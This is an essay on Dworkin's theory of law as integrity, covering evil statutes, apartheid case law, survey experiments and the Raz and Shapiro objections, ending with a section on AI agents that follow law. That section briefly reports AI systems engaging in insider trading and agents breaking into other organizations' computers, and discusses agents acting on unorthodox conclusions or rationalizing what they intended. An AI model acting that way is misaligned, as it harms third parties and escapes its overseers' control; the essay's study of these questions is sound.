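Dworkin's best reply, in *Justice for Hedgehogs*, is that the moral force can come from the structuring principles of his family example rather than from the odious principle. Under these principles, a reasonably legitimate government's decision can create a right even if the decision is unjust. Where no such principle applies, Dworkin accepted Hart's conclusion that the law creates no prima facie right.

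Dworkin distinguished the Fugitive Slave Act from Nazi edicts by the legitimacy of the governments that made them. He thought the American government was legitimate enough for the Act to count as law, so slaveholders had a political right to its enforcement. But he thought the moral case against enforcing it was much stronger, and that judges should have refused. He considered the Nazi government wholly illegitimate, so its edicts did not create even prima facie rights, and he thought it more accurate to deny that they were law. In his view, judges deciding whether to enforce them faced danger but no moral dilemma.

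This reply works for many ordinary unjust laws, such as an unfair tax passed by a fairly elected legislature. It is much less convincing for the Fugitive Slave Act. The people the Act sent into slavery had no share in the government that passed it, and that government did not treat them as members of the community. It is hard to see why fairness among citizens would give a slave owner any claim against someone those citizens had excluded. Dworkin's own account of associative obligations requires equal concern for every member.

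If Dworkin drops the claim that the American government was legitimate toward slaves, he may have to deny that many other societies had law, because few governments have shown equal concern for everyone they ruled. Dyzenhaus reports that Dworkin, in the manuscript of *Justice for Hedgehogs* but not in the published book, called it counterintuitive to think that most people in history had no moral duty to obey their community's laws.

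### Where the answers conflict

In 1975 Dworkin said that judges had legal grounds for refusing to return escaped slaves. In 2011 he said that the Fugitive Slave Act was law and gave slaveholders a right that morality outweighed. One could partly reconcile these claims by supposing that the law was unsettled until the Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1859, but Dworkin did not limit either claim in this way. He also changed his emphasis on whether the Nazis had law. In *Law's Empire* he accepted both answers, while in *Justice for Hedgehogs* he preferred to say that they did not.

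Dworkin called the problem of evil law "close to a verbal dispute", because everyone agrees that judges should not enforce such laws. But a judge who has to write an opinion needs to know which view is correct. She can honestly say that the owner has no legal right to win on the 1975 view, but on the 2011 view she has to openly refuse to enforce his legal right, lie about it or resign.

Green (2011), in *Expanding Law's Empire*, develops a version of interpretivism that would remove the conflict. He argues that the point of legality is to reach morally correct answers and treat people with equal respect, so a true proposition of law never conflicts with morality. This gives evil laws no moral force, but it fully accepts the other side of the dilemma, that an owner could never have had a legal right to recapture a slave. It also gives up Dworkin's view that integrity can require judges to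 follow principles that are less than perfectly just.

### Detention without trial in South Africa

Apartheid South Africa is a useful test because it had a racist parliament alongside an older common law that protected individual liberty. Dyzenhaus studied its judges in *Hard Cases in Wicked Legal Systems* (1991). His paper *The politics of executive-mindedness* (1991) discusses *Rossouw v Sachs* (1964). A 1963 statute let the police detain people suspected of various offences for up to 90 days. One detainee, the lawyer Albie Sachs, asked for reading and writing materials, which the statute did not mention. A lower court ruled for Sachs, but the Appellate Division, then the country's highest court, held that the detaining officer could decide whether he could have them.

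Judge Ogilvie Thompson admitted that the legislature should have been clearer on a matter so important to individual liberty. He looked for the legislature's intention in the statute's wording, circumstances and purpose, and concluded that the purpose was to "induce detainees to speak". Letting the police withhold books served that purpose. Dyzenhaus calls this a "plain fact" approach because it treats the statute's meaning as a fact about what legislators wanted. A minority of judges took what he calls a common law approach, reading statutes as if Parliament had intended to respect fairness, reasonableness and equality.

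Hercules could have ruled for Sachs. In 1912 a judge of the same court had said that prisoners keep the personal rights the law does not take away. This principle fits a statute that does not mention books, and it is morally better than one that lets the police deprive people of anything that might help them resist questioning. The case therefore supports Dworkin's 1975 claim that even an unjust system may give judges legal grounds for a just decision.

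But judges came to have less room for such decisions. In the same year, as Cameron (2017) notes in *Judges Justice and Public Power*, the court allowed the police to renew 90-day detentions indefinitely. According to Dyzenhaus, judges cited Ogilvie Thompson's approach in almost every important later decision that favored the government on security legislation. Each of these decisions became part of the history that Hercules's principles have to fit. Parliament could also rule out a generous reading by wording a statute more clearly. In 1953, after courts had required equal facilities for different races, it passed a statute that allowed unequal ones.

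Dyzenhaus recounts that by 1984 Raymond Wacks, a South African law professor who accepted Dworkin's theory, thought white supremacy had become the best theory of the country's law. He argued that judges therefore had a legal duty to use it in hard cases, and that liberal judges should resign. This result is worse than the one positivism implies, because a positivist judge who finds a gap in a racist statute has discretion to fill it decently, while Wacks's judge has to extend the racism.

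Hart's objection helps Dworkin here, because if white supremacy cannot justify anything, it cannot give a judge a duty to extend it. But the judge then needs another source for the principle she applies. Dyzenhaus suggests that she look to the democratic principles that justify having a legal order at all. Those principles would have helped Sachs, but they do not fit a parliament that most adults could not vote for. They are better described as standards that South African law failed to meet than as the best account of what its parliament had done.

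### Greenberg's treatment of the same statutes

On Greenberg's moral impact theory, nobody has to find a principle that justifies the Fugitive Slave Act, so Hart's objection does not arise. The Act's legal effect depends on how it changed what people ought to do. It probably gave some northerners a duty to warn or hide neighbors who were in danger of capture, but this was not a legal duty, because duties to resist a harmful measure do not arise in the legally proper way. The Act also created no legal duty to help slave owners unless people really ought to have helped them.

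The theory can treat each part of a wicked statute separately. Suppose Congress had amended the Act to let alleged slaves testify. A commissioner who held a hearing would then have had a duty to listen to them. Because the amendment improved their situation, that could be a legal duty, even though he had no legal duty to send anyone back.

A drawback of Greenberg's view is that a northerner who hid a fugitive slave did not violate a legal duty to return him, although many people who did this thought they were breaking an unjust law. Greenberg can say that they broke only a paper obligation. This explains why they spoke of breaking the law, but it is close to Dworkin's preinterpretive sense of law, and Hart could make the same reply to it.

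### Do people count an unjust statute as law?

Philosophers on both sides appeal to what people would ordinarily call law. *The Folk Concept of Law* (Flanagan and Hannikainen, 2020) examined this usage among students at Maynooth University in Ireland who had not yet studied legal philosophy. The students read about Figuria, an imaginary country whose constitution gives an elected assembly unlimited power to legislate and does not mention individual rights. The assembly bans interracial marriage because it believes in white supremacy. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated how far they agreed that there is a sense in which the statute is law, and that it is ultimately "not truly a law".

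The reported sample was 218 students, although some of the statistics imply 230. The average rating was 4.16 for the first statement and 4.50 for the second, where 4 is the midpoint. Another study gave each of 172 students one wicked statute and one harmless one. One of the wicked statutes took away women's property, and one of the harmless ones authorized random tax audits. The averages were 3.76 and 4.74 for the wicked statutes, and 5.16 and 3.74 for the harmless ones.

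A third study asked 300 people, half on the political left and half on the right, about divisive laws on subjects such as immigration and assisted suicide. The table groups the responses and combines the first two studies.

| Response | Wicked statutes | Divisive statutes |
|---|---|---|
| Fully law | 26% | 57% |
| Law in a sense, but not truly law | 30% | 23% |
| Not law in any sense | 35% | 12% |
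| Unclear | 10% | 8% |

Flanagan and Hannikainen conclude that most people think grave injustice makes a statute less of a law, but that ordinary moral disagreement does not. The difference between responses to wicked and harmless statutes supports this conclusion. But participants were nearly neutral on whether even the harmless statutes were "not truly" law, so the wording may have encouraged doubt.

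Emad Atiq, who reviewed the work for Jotwell, also wonders whether participants judged the statute by their own country's law instead of Figuria's, or gave answers they thought the researchers wanted. To check whether people were only expressing disapproval, the researchers had let half of one sample first say that the ban was immoral, but this made no difference to their answers. Atiq thinks the results show that intuitions vary widely, and that neither positivism nor its rivals can be called the ordinary view.

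*Lawful, but Not Really* (Flanagan and de Almeida 2024) asked 390 participants to choose a single answer about conduct that the fictional country of Figuria permits. Some read about immoral conduct, such as a husband's sexual violence against his wife, and others about neutral conduct, such as driving on a license more than a year old. Participants called the immoral conduct simply "lawful" 55 percent of the time and the neutral conduct 84 percent of the time. They chose "lawful in a sense, but ultimately not lawful at all" 36 percent of the time for immoral conduct and 10 percent for neutral conduct. Whether the legislature had lifted a ban or had never imposed one made no clear difference.

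These results weaken the claim that wicked statutes are obviously law. They do less to support interpretivism, because Dworkin's judge starts from a community's past decisions, and the descriptions of Figuria gave participants almost none to consider. People who think conduct is unlawful because it is immoral, even if no institution has ever prohibited it, may be going further than Dworkin did.

There is less evidence about lawyers. In *Apply the Laws, if They are Good*, Engelmann, de Almeida and colleagues (2024) surveyed 167 laypeople and 141 people with some legal training. The worse participants thought a law was, the less they thought judges should apply it, and this relationship was equally strong in both groups. It was strongest among people who believed that immoral laws are not valid. But the question was about the force of law, so lawyers who disagreed about whether the Fugitive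 Slave Act was valid could still have agreed that judges should refuse to apply it.

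## Whether finding the law collapses into moral judgment

Critics often say that on Dworkin's theory, finding the law collapses into deciding what is morally right. The word "collapse" covers three complaints:

- Legal facts are only moral facts, so past statutes and decisions make no real difference to what the law is.
- A judge who follows the theory ends up enforcing her personal convictions.
- Law of this kind cannot settle disputes, because people have to reopen them to find out what it requires.

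One of these complaints could be right even if another is wrong. If all judges held the same moral views, for example, their decisions might be quite predictable even if the law were nothing but morality.

### Do past decisions make a difference?

An invented example shows the different roles of history and moral judgment in finding the law. Ana grows seedlings for sale. Her neighbor Ben promises to water them for free while she is away, so she turns down another offer of help. Ben forgets, the seedlings die, and Ana sues him for their value.

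No statute covers promises to do something for free, but the country's courts have decided twenty claims about broken ones. Ben had nothing to gain from his promise, but in all twenty cases the person who made the promise had hoped to gain from it, and the claimant had relied on it. A garage, for instance, had offered a free repair to win a new customer.

Two judges accept integrity but disagree about why people should pay for breaking such promises. One thinks they should pay because others rely on the promises. The other thinks anyone who makes a promise to gain an advantage should bear the cost of breaking it. The table gives their verdicts under two histories.

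| Past decisions | Judge who thinks reliance matters | Judge who thinks gain matters |
|---|---|---|
| Courts enforced all twenty promises | Ana wins | Ben wins |
| Courts enforced none of them | Ben wins | Ben wins |

The judge who thinks reliance matters must decide Ana's case differently if the precedents change and nothing else does. If courts enforced the promises, she rules for Ana. If they refused, she cannot rule for Ana on any principle that fits the record, because the earlier claimants had also relied on promises and still lost. She has to look for another principle, such as that people who want a court's protection should sign a contract.

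If the twenty enforced promises stay the same and only the judge's moral view changes, the verdict about Ben can still change, because reliance and gain explain those decisions equally well but give different answers in his case. History and moral judgment therefore each affect the verdict.

A critic can reply that the precedents matter to this judge only because she also holds the moral conviction that the state should apply the same principles to Ana as to everyone else. A pragmatist who shared her view about reliance might order Ben to pay under either history. Interpretivists rightly accept the critic's point, since they hold that moral principles explain why history matters at all. In that sense legal facts are moral facts. But history still matters, just as a promise matters even though a moral principle makes it binding.

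The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that legal rights cannot change unless the relevant social facts do. The table's columns represent two opinions about promises, and at most one of them is right. Sound moral principles do not change from year to year, so a lawyer who wants to know how the law has changed since last year has to find out what institutions have done.

### Results the judge thinks unjust

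If the courts refused all twenty claims, the judge who thinks reliance matters has to rule against Ana, even though she believes Ana deserves compensation. If the law holds car makers liable for accidents that were not their fault, integrity may give her a reason to treat the maker of a washing machine the same way, even if she thinks such liability is wrong. These results would be impossible if the law were whatever the judge considered just.

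Dworkin also thought that an unjust requirement could have some moral force. Green discusses his example of a community that generally treats its members as equals but expects daughters to defer to their fathers about whom they marry. Dworkin thought the requirement was unjust and that justice might require a daughter to disobey it. But he also thought that she should regret disobeying, and that her father could expect an apology. Green, following another legal philosopher, Leslie Green, replies that this regret shows only that she has a separate duty to respect her father's wishes or her community. This seems right, because a daughter might owe her father a considerate explanation without having any duty to let him choose her husband.

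Green accepts the charge of collapse, since he holds that true propositions of law never conflict with morality. But he thinks the law can still be less than ideal. Suppose the best rate of income tax would be 11.5 percent and the legislature sets it at 12. Green thinks a court should uphold the statute out of respect for democracy and the separation of powers, so people have a legal duty to pay 12 percent. If the legislature set the rate at 99 percent, the injustice would outweigh these reasons, and the statute would be unlawful.

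Past statutes therefore still matter on Green's view, but precedents matter much less. He compares precedents to earlier contributions to a moral inquiry, which later judges should study but follow only if they are correct. Lower courts may still have to obey higher ones for the sake of efficiency. A high court judge who agreed with Green and thought reliance mattered could rule for Ana even if twenty earlier claimants had lost.

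Green points to *R v R* (1991), in which the House of Lords abandoned the old doctrine that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. He thinks the judges got the law right rather than changing it. That view fits this case well, since nearly everyone now thinks the old doctrine was indefensible. But it also implies that lawyers who stated the doctrine fifty years earlier were wrong about the law of their own time, even though every court would have agreed with them. Dworkin's theory of law as integrity is closer to how lawyers ordinarily talk because it lets a bad precedent count as law, but he then has to explain why the precedent deserves to be followed.

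### The judge's own convictions

Even if history makes a difference, a judge might be able to interpret it however she likes. She decides which past rulings were mistakes and how closely a principle must fit the rest, and on Dworkin's account both judgments are partly moral. A judge who favors Ana could say that all twenty refusals were mistakes.

Her own conduct in other cases is the main restraint on her. If she dismisses twenty unanimous decisions because she dislikes them, she will find it hard to rely later on a shorter line of decisions that supports a principle she likes. If a judge explains her standard of fit in public, lawyers can show when she departs from it. This constrains each judge separately, so two judges can each be consistent and still disagree about how much fit is enough.

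Green thinks the difficulty goes deeper, because there is no agreed list of materials for a principle to fit. British courts refer to academic writing and foreign decisions as well as statutes and cases. According to Green, German courts often find academic commentary as persuasive as past decisions. Arrests are also official decisions, but nobody thinks a theory of law has to justify police arresting young black men more often than young white women for the same offences. Green concludes that a judge needs a moral reason to count anything as legal material.

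This does not let her choose her materials case by case, because the reasons for including statutes, such as respect for democracy, apply equally to statutes she dislikes. Green accepts that his argument would change current practice very little, since we can already give moral reasons for including statutes and excluding patterns of arrest.

Dworkin gave a more general answer in "Hard Cases", where he distinguished two ways in which a judge may rely on a conviction. She might treat the fact that she holds it as a reason for her decision, which would be improper because the parties' rights do not depend on her opinions. Or she might rely on the conviction being sound, which Dworkin thought no judge could avoid. A judge who follows the plain meaning of statutes has to believe that fair notice or democracy requires it, and colleagues who value democracy just as much may disagree. Hart's judge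 relies on her moral views more openly, because she makes new law when the existing rules do not settle a case.

Dworkin is right that a method of interpretation needs a political defense, but some methods call for moral judgment much more often than others. A judge who adopts plain meaning on democratic grounds may decide many cases without further moral reasoning, while Hercules has to ask in each hard case which principle is morally best. Two judges who disagree about justice could both adopt plain meaning and reach the same results. Dworkin's argument shows that every judge depends on political conviction somewhere, but not that all judges depend on it equally.

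### Experiments on broken rules

*Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (2023), by Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, reports six psychology experiments on how far moral reactions affect judgments about rules. The 2,473 participants, most of them online workers and the rest law students in Ireland, read about someone's conduct and judged whether it violated a written rule.

One experiment gave 127 students rules with either a good or an evil purpose. A nuclear power plant, for example, admitted only trained personnel to its control room, either for safety or to hide inhumane research on radiation. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that someone had violated the rule. When a person obeyed the words of a rule but defeated its good purpose, the average was 3.96, compared with 1.62 when the person respected both. When the purpose was evil, defeating it made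 little difference, with an average of 2.30 compared with 1.83 when the person respected both. Participants were therefore not simply deferring to whoever made the rule. The words still mattered more than the purpose. Ratings averaged 4.55 when a person broke the words without defeating the purpose, whether the purpose was good or evil.

In another experiment, 168 students considered four rules, including a city's ban on dogs in restaurants, introduced because of unruly pets. In one story, a blind customer breaks the words of the ban by bringing in a well-behaved guide dog, which the customer treats either cruelly or kindly. Across all four rules, conduct that broke only the words received an average rating of 4.37 when the person was blameworthy for some other reason and 2.60 when the person was not. Dworkin's judge may use only moral reasons that bear on how the rule affects people's rights,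 and an owner's cruelty has nothing to do with whether the ban covers guide dogs. The result therefore supports the worry about personal convictions better than it supports Dworkin.

Participants might have said "violated" only to express disapproval. A third experiment therefore asked 213 people separately whether the conduct was wrong and whether it broke the rule. When conduct broke only the words of a rule, blameworthiness still raised the average violation rating from 4.06 to 4.74, a much smaller difference than before.

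Time to think also affected participants' answers. Some had to answer within four seconds, while others had to wait 15 seconds and explain their answer in writing. The figures are the share of participants who said the person had violated the rule.

| Conduct | Under time pressure | After a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the words but not the purpose | 52% | 67% |
| Defeated the purpose but not the words | 43% | 26% |

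The paper reports a sample of 359 people for this experiment, although its table of results implies 531. Reflection made participants rely more on the text, but purpose still affected their judgments. If judges respond in the same way, a court that takes months to decide a case may be less influenced by immediate moral reactions than a police officer on the street. But the participants were not judges, and they read short descriptions without precedents or arguments from opposing lawyers.

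In two further experiments, a rule's purpose counted for more when people could easily guess it from its wording, whether or not the person in the story knew that purpose. This resembles a principle of fair notice, which an interpretivist might use to decide how a statute's purpose affects the law.

Legal judgments can also influence moral ones. Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral*, reports that people judged the same action more wrong when they learned that it was illegal. In the experiment on good and evil purposes, participants rated how bad each person's conduct was after judging whether it broke the rule. Their verdict may have affected their moral rating, so the close correlation between the two does not by itself show that disapproval caused the verdict.

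None of these results can settle the dispute between Dworkin and the positivists. A positivist can say that people are making a mistake when they let an owner's cruelty affect their reading of a dog ban, and Dworkin would agree.

### Raz's argument from authority

The complaint that Dworkin's law could not settle disputes owes most to Joseph Raz. Raz (1985), in *Authority, Law and Morality*, argued roughly as follows:

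- Legal officials claim that the law has legitimate authority over the people it governs.
- This claim may be false, since a government may be wicked or incompetent, but law must at least be the kind of thing that could have authority.
- An authority does its job by weighing the reasons that apply to people and giving them a directive to follow instead of weighing those reasons themselves.
- A directive can do this only if people can find out what it says without weighing the same reasons again.
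- On Dworkin's theory, people often have to weigh those reasons to find out what the law is.
- So law as Dworkin describes it could not have the authority that officials claim for it.

Raz compares an authority to an arbitrator. Suppose two business partners ask an arbitrator to divide their profits fairly, and they learn only that her decision was the fair one. Even if that is true, it does not help them, because they were arguing about what was fair. They need to be able to find out what she decided without first settling that argument.

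Philosophical Disquisitions (2013) identifies two conditions in Raz's argument. The partners' case illustrates the first, the identification condition. The second, the agency condition, requires a directive to present somebody's view of how people should behave. Dworkin's theory seems to fail this condition too, because nobody may ever have thought of the principle that best justifies a body of law. Raz criticizes Dworkin's view under the name "coherence thesis" (Leiter Reports, 2010).

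An interpretivist can answer that working out a statute's effect usually requires different moral reasons from the ones the statute was meant to settle. In the single-lane bridge example, the legislature decided which drivers should wait. A judge explains why that decision counts by appealing to democracy and fair notice, and she need not ask again whether southbound or northbound drivers should go first. Raz's argument does not rule out moral reasoning of this kind.

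This answer does not work for a case like *McLoughlin*, where Hercules asks who should bear the cost of a mother's shock, which is what the parties dispute. But Raz's own theory does not give the parties a legal answer either, because he thinks the judge has discretion when no source settles the question. His argument is most damaging where a source seems to settle the question and moral reasons reopen it. In *Riggs*, Elmer could learn from the statutes that a valid will passes property to the people it names, but on Dworkin's theory he also had to ask whether a murderer should inherit.

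Interpretivists can also question whether law needs authority of Raz's kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they do not have to say that a legal duty is a duty to do something because an institution said so. On Dworkin's account of political association, citizens owe their legal duties to one another. They can still use familiar statements of the rules as shortcuts, although any such statement is open to correction. Raz could reply that a rule people may always correct by going back to the reasons behind it has not replaced those reasons. He would be right about that drawback, but whether it is too serious depends on how often people would have grounds for a correction, and drivers at the bridge would rarely have any.

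*Is Raz's Critique Correct?* (2025) also defends Dworkin, but draws on the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer's account of authority. Gadamer thought that people accept an authority because they recognize that its judgment is better than theirs, so accepting it is an exercise of reason, not blind obedience. The essay concludes that legal authority depends on being able to justify the law's content, which Dworkin's method makes possible. This argument may explain why someone should trust an authority, but not how she can use its decisions. A patient may have excellent reasons to trust her doctor, but she also has to be able to read the prescription without working out for herself which drug she needs.

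### Shapiro's argument from trust

Scott Shapiro develops a related objection in *Legality* (2011). He thinks that people make laws partly because they do not fully trust one another's judgment. The designers of the United States Constitution divided power among several institutions because they feared what any one of them might do with it. But Dworkin's method involves so much moral and political judgment that only very able and fair-minded people could use it well. Shapiro argues that interpreting a system built on distrust should not require more trust than its designers were willing to give.

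A parent who doubts a new babysitter's judgment might leave a list of rules, including bed at eight. Suppose the babysitter decides the rules are best justified by a concern for the child's happiness, and lets him stay up until ten. She may be right about what would make him happy. But the parent wrote the list so that the evening would not depend on the babysitter's opinion about that.

An interpretivist can treat distrust of judges as one of the moral reasons that determine how a text affects the law. If judges in a country are corrupt or poorly trained, fairness to litigants may require a simple method, such as following the plain meaning of statutes. But each judge would still have to decide how far judges like her can be trusted, and the least trustworthy judges may well overrate themselves the most.

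Shapiro would have her look instead at how the system's designers distributed trust. That removes one temptation, but she would need to be a skilled historian to do it well. Distrust is also not always a reason to prefer simple methods. The United States Constitution limits what elected legislators may do, partly in abstract language about due process and cruel punishments. If its designers trusted judges more than legislators to apply those clauses, Shapiro's approach could lead judges to something like Dworkin's moral reading of them. Shapiro would still justify that reading by the designers' trust in judges, whereas Dworkin would say that it best justifies the Constitution.

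## What an AI system would have to do to follow law as integrity

Shapiro's question about how far to trust an interpreter also arises for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some legal scholars want developers to build these agents to obey the law. If Dworkin was right about what law is, an agent could not always do this by looking up rules.

### Law instead of company values

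In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent should be loyal to the person it works for, but only within the law. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. They worry most about government, where immunity rules often protect officials from lawsuits. They would start with core parts of constitutional and criminal law, since requiring agents to obey every law may be too burdensome.

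They prefer law to values chosen by the agent's developer. Their example of the trouble such values can cause is Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 generated racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943 and led to complaints of political bias. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarizes the advantages of law: democratic institutions enact it, it comes from a small set of authoritative sources, it is usually more precise than morality, and it has procedures for settling disputes about what it means.

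Dworkin's theory blurs the contrast between law and values. If moral principles help to determine what the law is, an agent in a hard case needs moral judgment to find the law. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents will need at least "descriptive ethical reasoning", which presumably means working out what moral standards people hold. Law as integrity also requires agents to judge which standards are sound. The last advantage of law over values remains, because on any of these theories courts can settle legal disputes with authority, which they cannot do for ethical disputes.

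In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) consider not only making AI systems comply with legal rules, but also using legal methods of interpretation to guide their decisions and borrowing legal structures such as the duties an employee owes an employer. These methods of interpretation could help even with instructions that are not law. Suppose a user asks a system to identify the owner of an anonymous social media account, and the developer has told the system only to "respect privacy". The system could compare the request with earlier cases and ask what the instruction is for.

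Kolt and colleagues deliberately don't side with either Hart or Dworkin, but they say a designer has to choose a method of interpretation, such as textualism, originalism or purposivism. On Dworkin's view, a designer who chooses textualism takes a position on the grounds of law, as Burger and Powell did in the snail darter case, and that position may be wrong.

They also wrote that AI systems could not yet do the moral reasoning Dworkin's approach requires, though they expected this to change. Such a change would be hard to detect, because researchers can check a system's answer against a clear statute but have no agreed answer to use where competent lawyers disagree.

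Many violations raise no such difficulty. Kolt and colleagues note that some AI systems have already engaged in insider trading. In 2026, developers disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' computers. Recognizing that an unauthorized break-in is illegal doesn't require a theory of hard cases. The problem in such cases is getting the agent to comply, and O'Keefe and colleagues say current training methods cannot guarantee that it will.

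### One estate, four instructions

In an invented case, a trust company uses an AI agent to administer estates. One of them belonged to Victor, who left everything in his will to his nephew Leo. A jury has convicted Leo of murdering Victor. If Leo cannot inherit, the estate goes to Victor's sister Ruth. Under the state's statute, property passes to the people named in a valid will, with no exception for killers. The state's highest court has never decided whether a murderer can inherit from his victim, but it has refused to let a murderer collect his victim's life insurance or a swindler keep land he got by fraud.

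The company could tell the agent to follow the text of the statute. The agent would then pay Leo, following Judge Gray's reasoning in *Riggs*. This instruction is simple to carry out, and an auditor can easily check whether the agent has followed it. But the agent would have no reason to treat the case as unusual, because the will is valid and the statute is clear.

The company could instead tell the agent to predict what the courts would hold. O'Keefe and colleagues find this more appealing than letting an agent rely on its own judgment, because it ties the agent to an existing human authority. Suppose four of the court's seven judges nearly always follow the literal words of statutes. The agent would predict that Leo would win four to three, and would pay him. If one of the four then retired and her successor read statutes as Judge Earl did, the agent would pay Ruth, although no statute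 or precedent had changed.

The prediction should exclude some factors that affect a court's decision. An agent must not reason that an action is lawful because the agent could hide the evidence or bribe the judge. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the task to an "Erie guess", in which an American federal court predicts how a state's highest court would rule on a question of state law. The federal court should not base its guess on a state judge's willingness to take bribes. O'Keefe and colleagues also point out that courts are unlikely ever to consider some rules that bind government officials, so an agent working for government may have little basis for its predictions.

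Dworkin would object that a forecast of four votes to three does not establish whether Leo has a right to the estate. The seven judges could not decide the case by predicting their own votes. The agent is not a judge, so a prediction may be good evidence for it. But if the judges look for the principles behind their earlier decisions, the agent will have to do the same to predict their votes well.

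A third instruction is to act on the best interpretation of institutional history. The agent would look for principles that could justify the insurance and fraud decisions. The principle that no one may profit from his own wrong fits both. A principle that courts must always enforce documents as written does not fit the insurance decision, because it would have given the murderer the money. The agent would also have to consider whether wills are different, perhaps because a statute governs them in detail. If it found no good reason to treat them differently, it would pay Ruth.

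O'Keefe and colleagues see two dangers in this kind of independent judgment. An agent might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them, which could unsettle the legal system. It might also find that the law is indeterminate, not just hard to discern. They add that people would need a way to tell whether an agent had tried in good faith to follow a reasonable interpretation or had only rationalized what it already intended to do.

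Finally, the company could tell the agent to ask or refrain when the law is unclear. The agent would then pay nobody and recommend that the company ask a court for instructions. O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to be able to consult lawyers in hard cases, and Kolt and colleagues note that the law sometimes obliges a human agent to seek clarification from the person she works for. But here the company can clarify only what it wants, not who is entitled to the estate. Waiting also leaves the rightful heir without the money until a court rules.

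Now change one fact. Leo pushed Victor during an argument, Victor fell and died, and the jury convicted Leo of manslaughter, not murder.

| Instruction | If Leo murdered Victor | If Leo committed manslaughter |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the text | Pay Leo | Pay Leo |
| Predict the courts | Pay Leo, expecting a vote of 4 to 3 | Pay Leo, probably with more confidence |
| Act on the best interpretation | Pay Ruth | Depends on which principle is morally better |
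| Ask or refrain | Pay nobody and ask a court | Pay nobody and ask a court |

The change matters most to the agent looking for the best interpretation. The murderer in the insurance case and the swindler both acted deliberately, so their cases fit two principles equally well: that no one may profit from any crime, and that no one may profit from a deliberate wrong. Ruth wins under the first, and Leo, who did not mean to kill, has a good argument under the second. The agent has to judge which principle is more just, and its answer depends on the values it acquired in training.

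### Caputo's parallel between judging and training

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025), Caputo argues that judging and training AI models have the same structure. A judge looks for patterns in precedents and extends them to a new case. When several extensions are equally consistent with the precedents, she chooses among them by considering justice or some other value.

A developer first trains a language model on a large body of text, and the model learns which words tend to follow others. After "Once upon a", for example, the likely next word is "time". Caputo compares this text to precedent. A likely answer may still be harmful, so the developer trains the model further to make some answers more likely than others. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a second model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better follows a list of written principles.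 The developer uses these choices to train the first model. In Dworkin's terms, the text provides something like fit, and the written principles provide something like justification.

Caputo takes from Dworkin the idea that broad moral principles can guide a choice among several answers that past decisions allow. From Sunstein he takes the idea that people can often agree about particular cases without agreeing on principles. A team at the University of Washington has proposed a method of training models that relies on such agreement. The team collected legal questions, many from an online forum, and asked experts which facts would change their answers. It then used a model to rewrite each question with those facts altered, and asked members of the public to judge an AI system's responses. In an inheritance case, a developer could vary how the heir caused the death and whether he meant to.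 When Caputo wrote, nobody had used the method to train a language model.

He would combine the two approaches, because a word like "fairness" gets much of its content from examples, and examples help little unless one knows which similarities matter. He also suggests in a footnote that a model with a vast memory and unlimited patience may be Hercules. Such a model would have Hercules's time and some of his learning, but it would not necessarily interpret the law as Hercules does.

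One weakness in the parallel is that training text includes novels, advertisements and arguments between strangers as well as court opinions, so it is not institutional history. Hercules has to account for a past decision because a court with authority made it, and because the state should treat the next person on the same principles. No one has a duty to treat Leo or Ruth consistently with what people write on the internet. A pattern can also be common in text even if no principle justifies it.

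The written principles also differ from Hercules's. He looks for principles that would justify the record he has inherited, whereas a developer can write whatever principles it likes. Anthropic drew its 2023 constitution for Claude from sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, and did not have to show that the principles justified the text it had trained the model on. This is closer to hybrid interpretivism, in which a judge corrects given materials by an outside standard, than to pure interpretivism.

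The text and the principles are also less independent than the parallel suggests. Caputo describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave a model little more than the principle that it should do what is "good for humanity". That model detected harmful answers better than one trained on human ratings. But the principle is so vague that a model has to rely on its training text to interpret it, and may favor whatever views are common there. If a model's sense of fit and sense of value come from the same text, one is a weaker check on the other than Dworkin supposed in his reply to Fish.

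### Whose sense of justice?

Outside influences also shape a human judge's convictions, but judges hold office under public rules and differ from one another. The policies that shape an AI model usually come from a few people at one company. According to Kolt and colleagues, Anthropic's revised constitution of 2026 no longer incorporates legal texts, as the first did, and is meant to give more guidance about conflicts between values. That may make Claude's choices easier to understand, but Anthropic still decides what the guidance is.

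Developers could ask the public for principles instead. Caputo reports that Anthropic gathered suggestions from about a thousand people and reduced them to 75 principles, roughly half of which overlapped with its own. A model trained on the public's list performed as well as the original and showed less bias. But where participants disagreed, such as over whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, the majority's view prevailed. Hercules gives some weight to public opinion as a matter of fairness, but he would not let a majority decide what rights everyone else has.

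### An agent is usually not a judge

Hercules decides cases with a court's authority, but an agent administering an estate is more like a citizen who has to act before any court has ruled. In *Law's Empire*, Dworkin held that each citizen is still responsible for working out what the community's principles require.

He had considered what this means in practice in an essay on civil disobedience, included in *Taking Rights Seriously*. When the law is doubtful, a citizen might assume the worst and comply. She might instead follow her own judgment until a court rules against her, or even after that, while taking the ruling into account. Dworkin preferred the last option. If everyone complied with doubtful laws, courts would hear fewer of the arguments that lead them to correct mistakes. In 1940, for example, the United States Supreme Court allowed schools to make children salute the flag, and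 three years later it reversed itself.

This answers the claim that only judges need a view about hard cases, but it does not show that an agent should act on its view as freely as a citizen may. A citizen who defies a doubtful law often does so out of conscience, and she risks punishment if she is wrong. As Lawfare points out, an agent that simply does what its user wants does not fear prison or losing its reputation. The agent in the example is also handling other people's property. A careful human executor who thought that Ruth should inherit would ask a court before giving her the money, rather than act on her own theory.

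Still, something would be lost if agents never acted on a doubtful reading. O'Keefe and colleagues think some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to develop, and Kolt and colleagues worry about AI systems that never contest an entrenched interpretation. An agent could lawfully avoid part of this loss by telling the company that the usual reading may be wrong and setting out the argument for a court.

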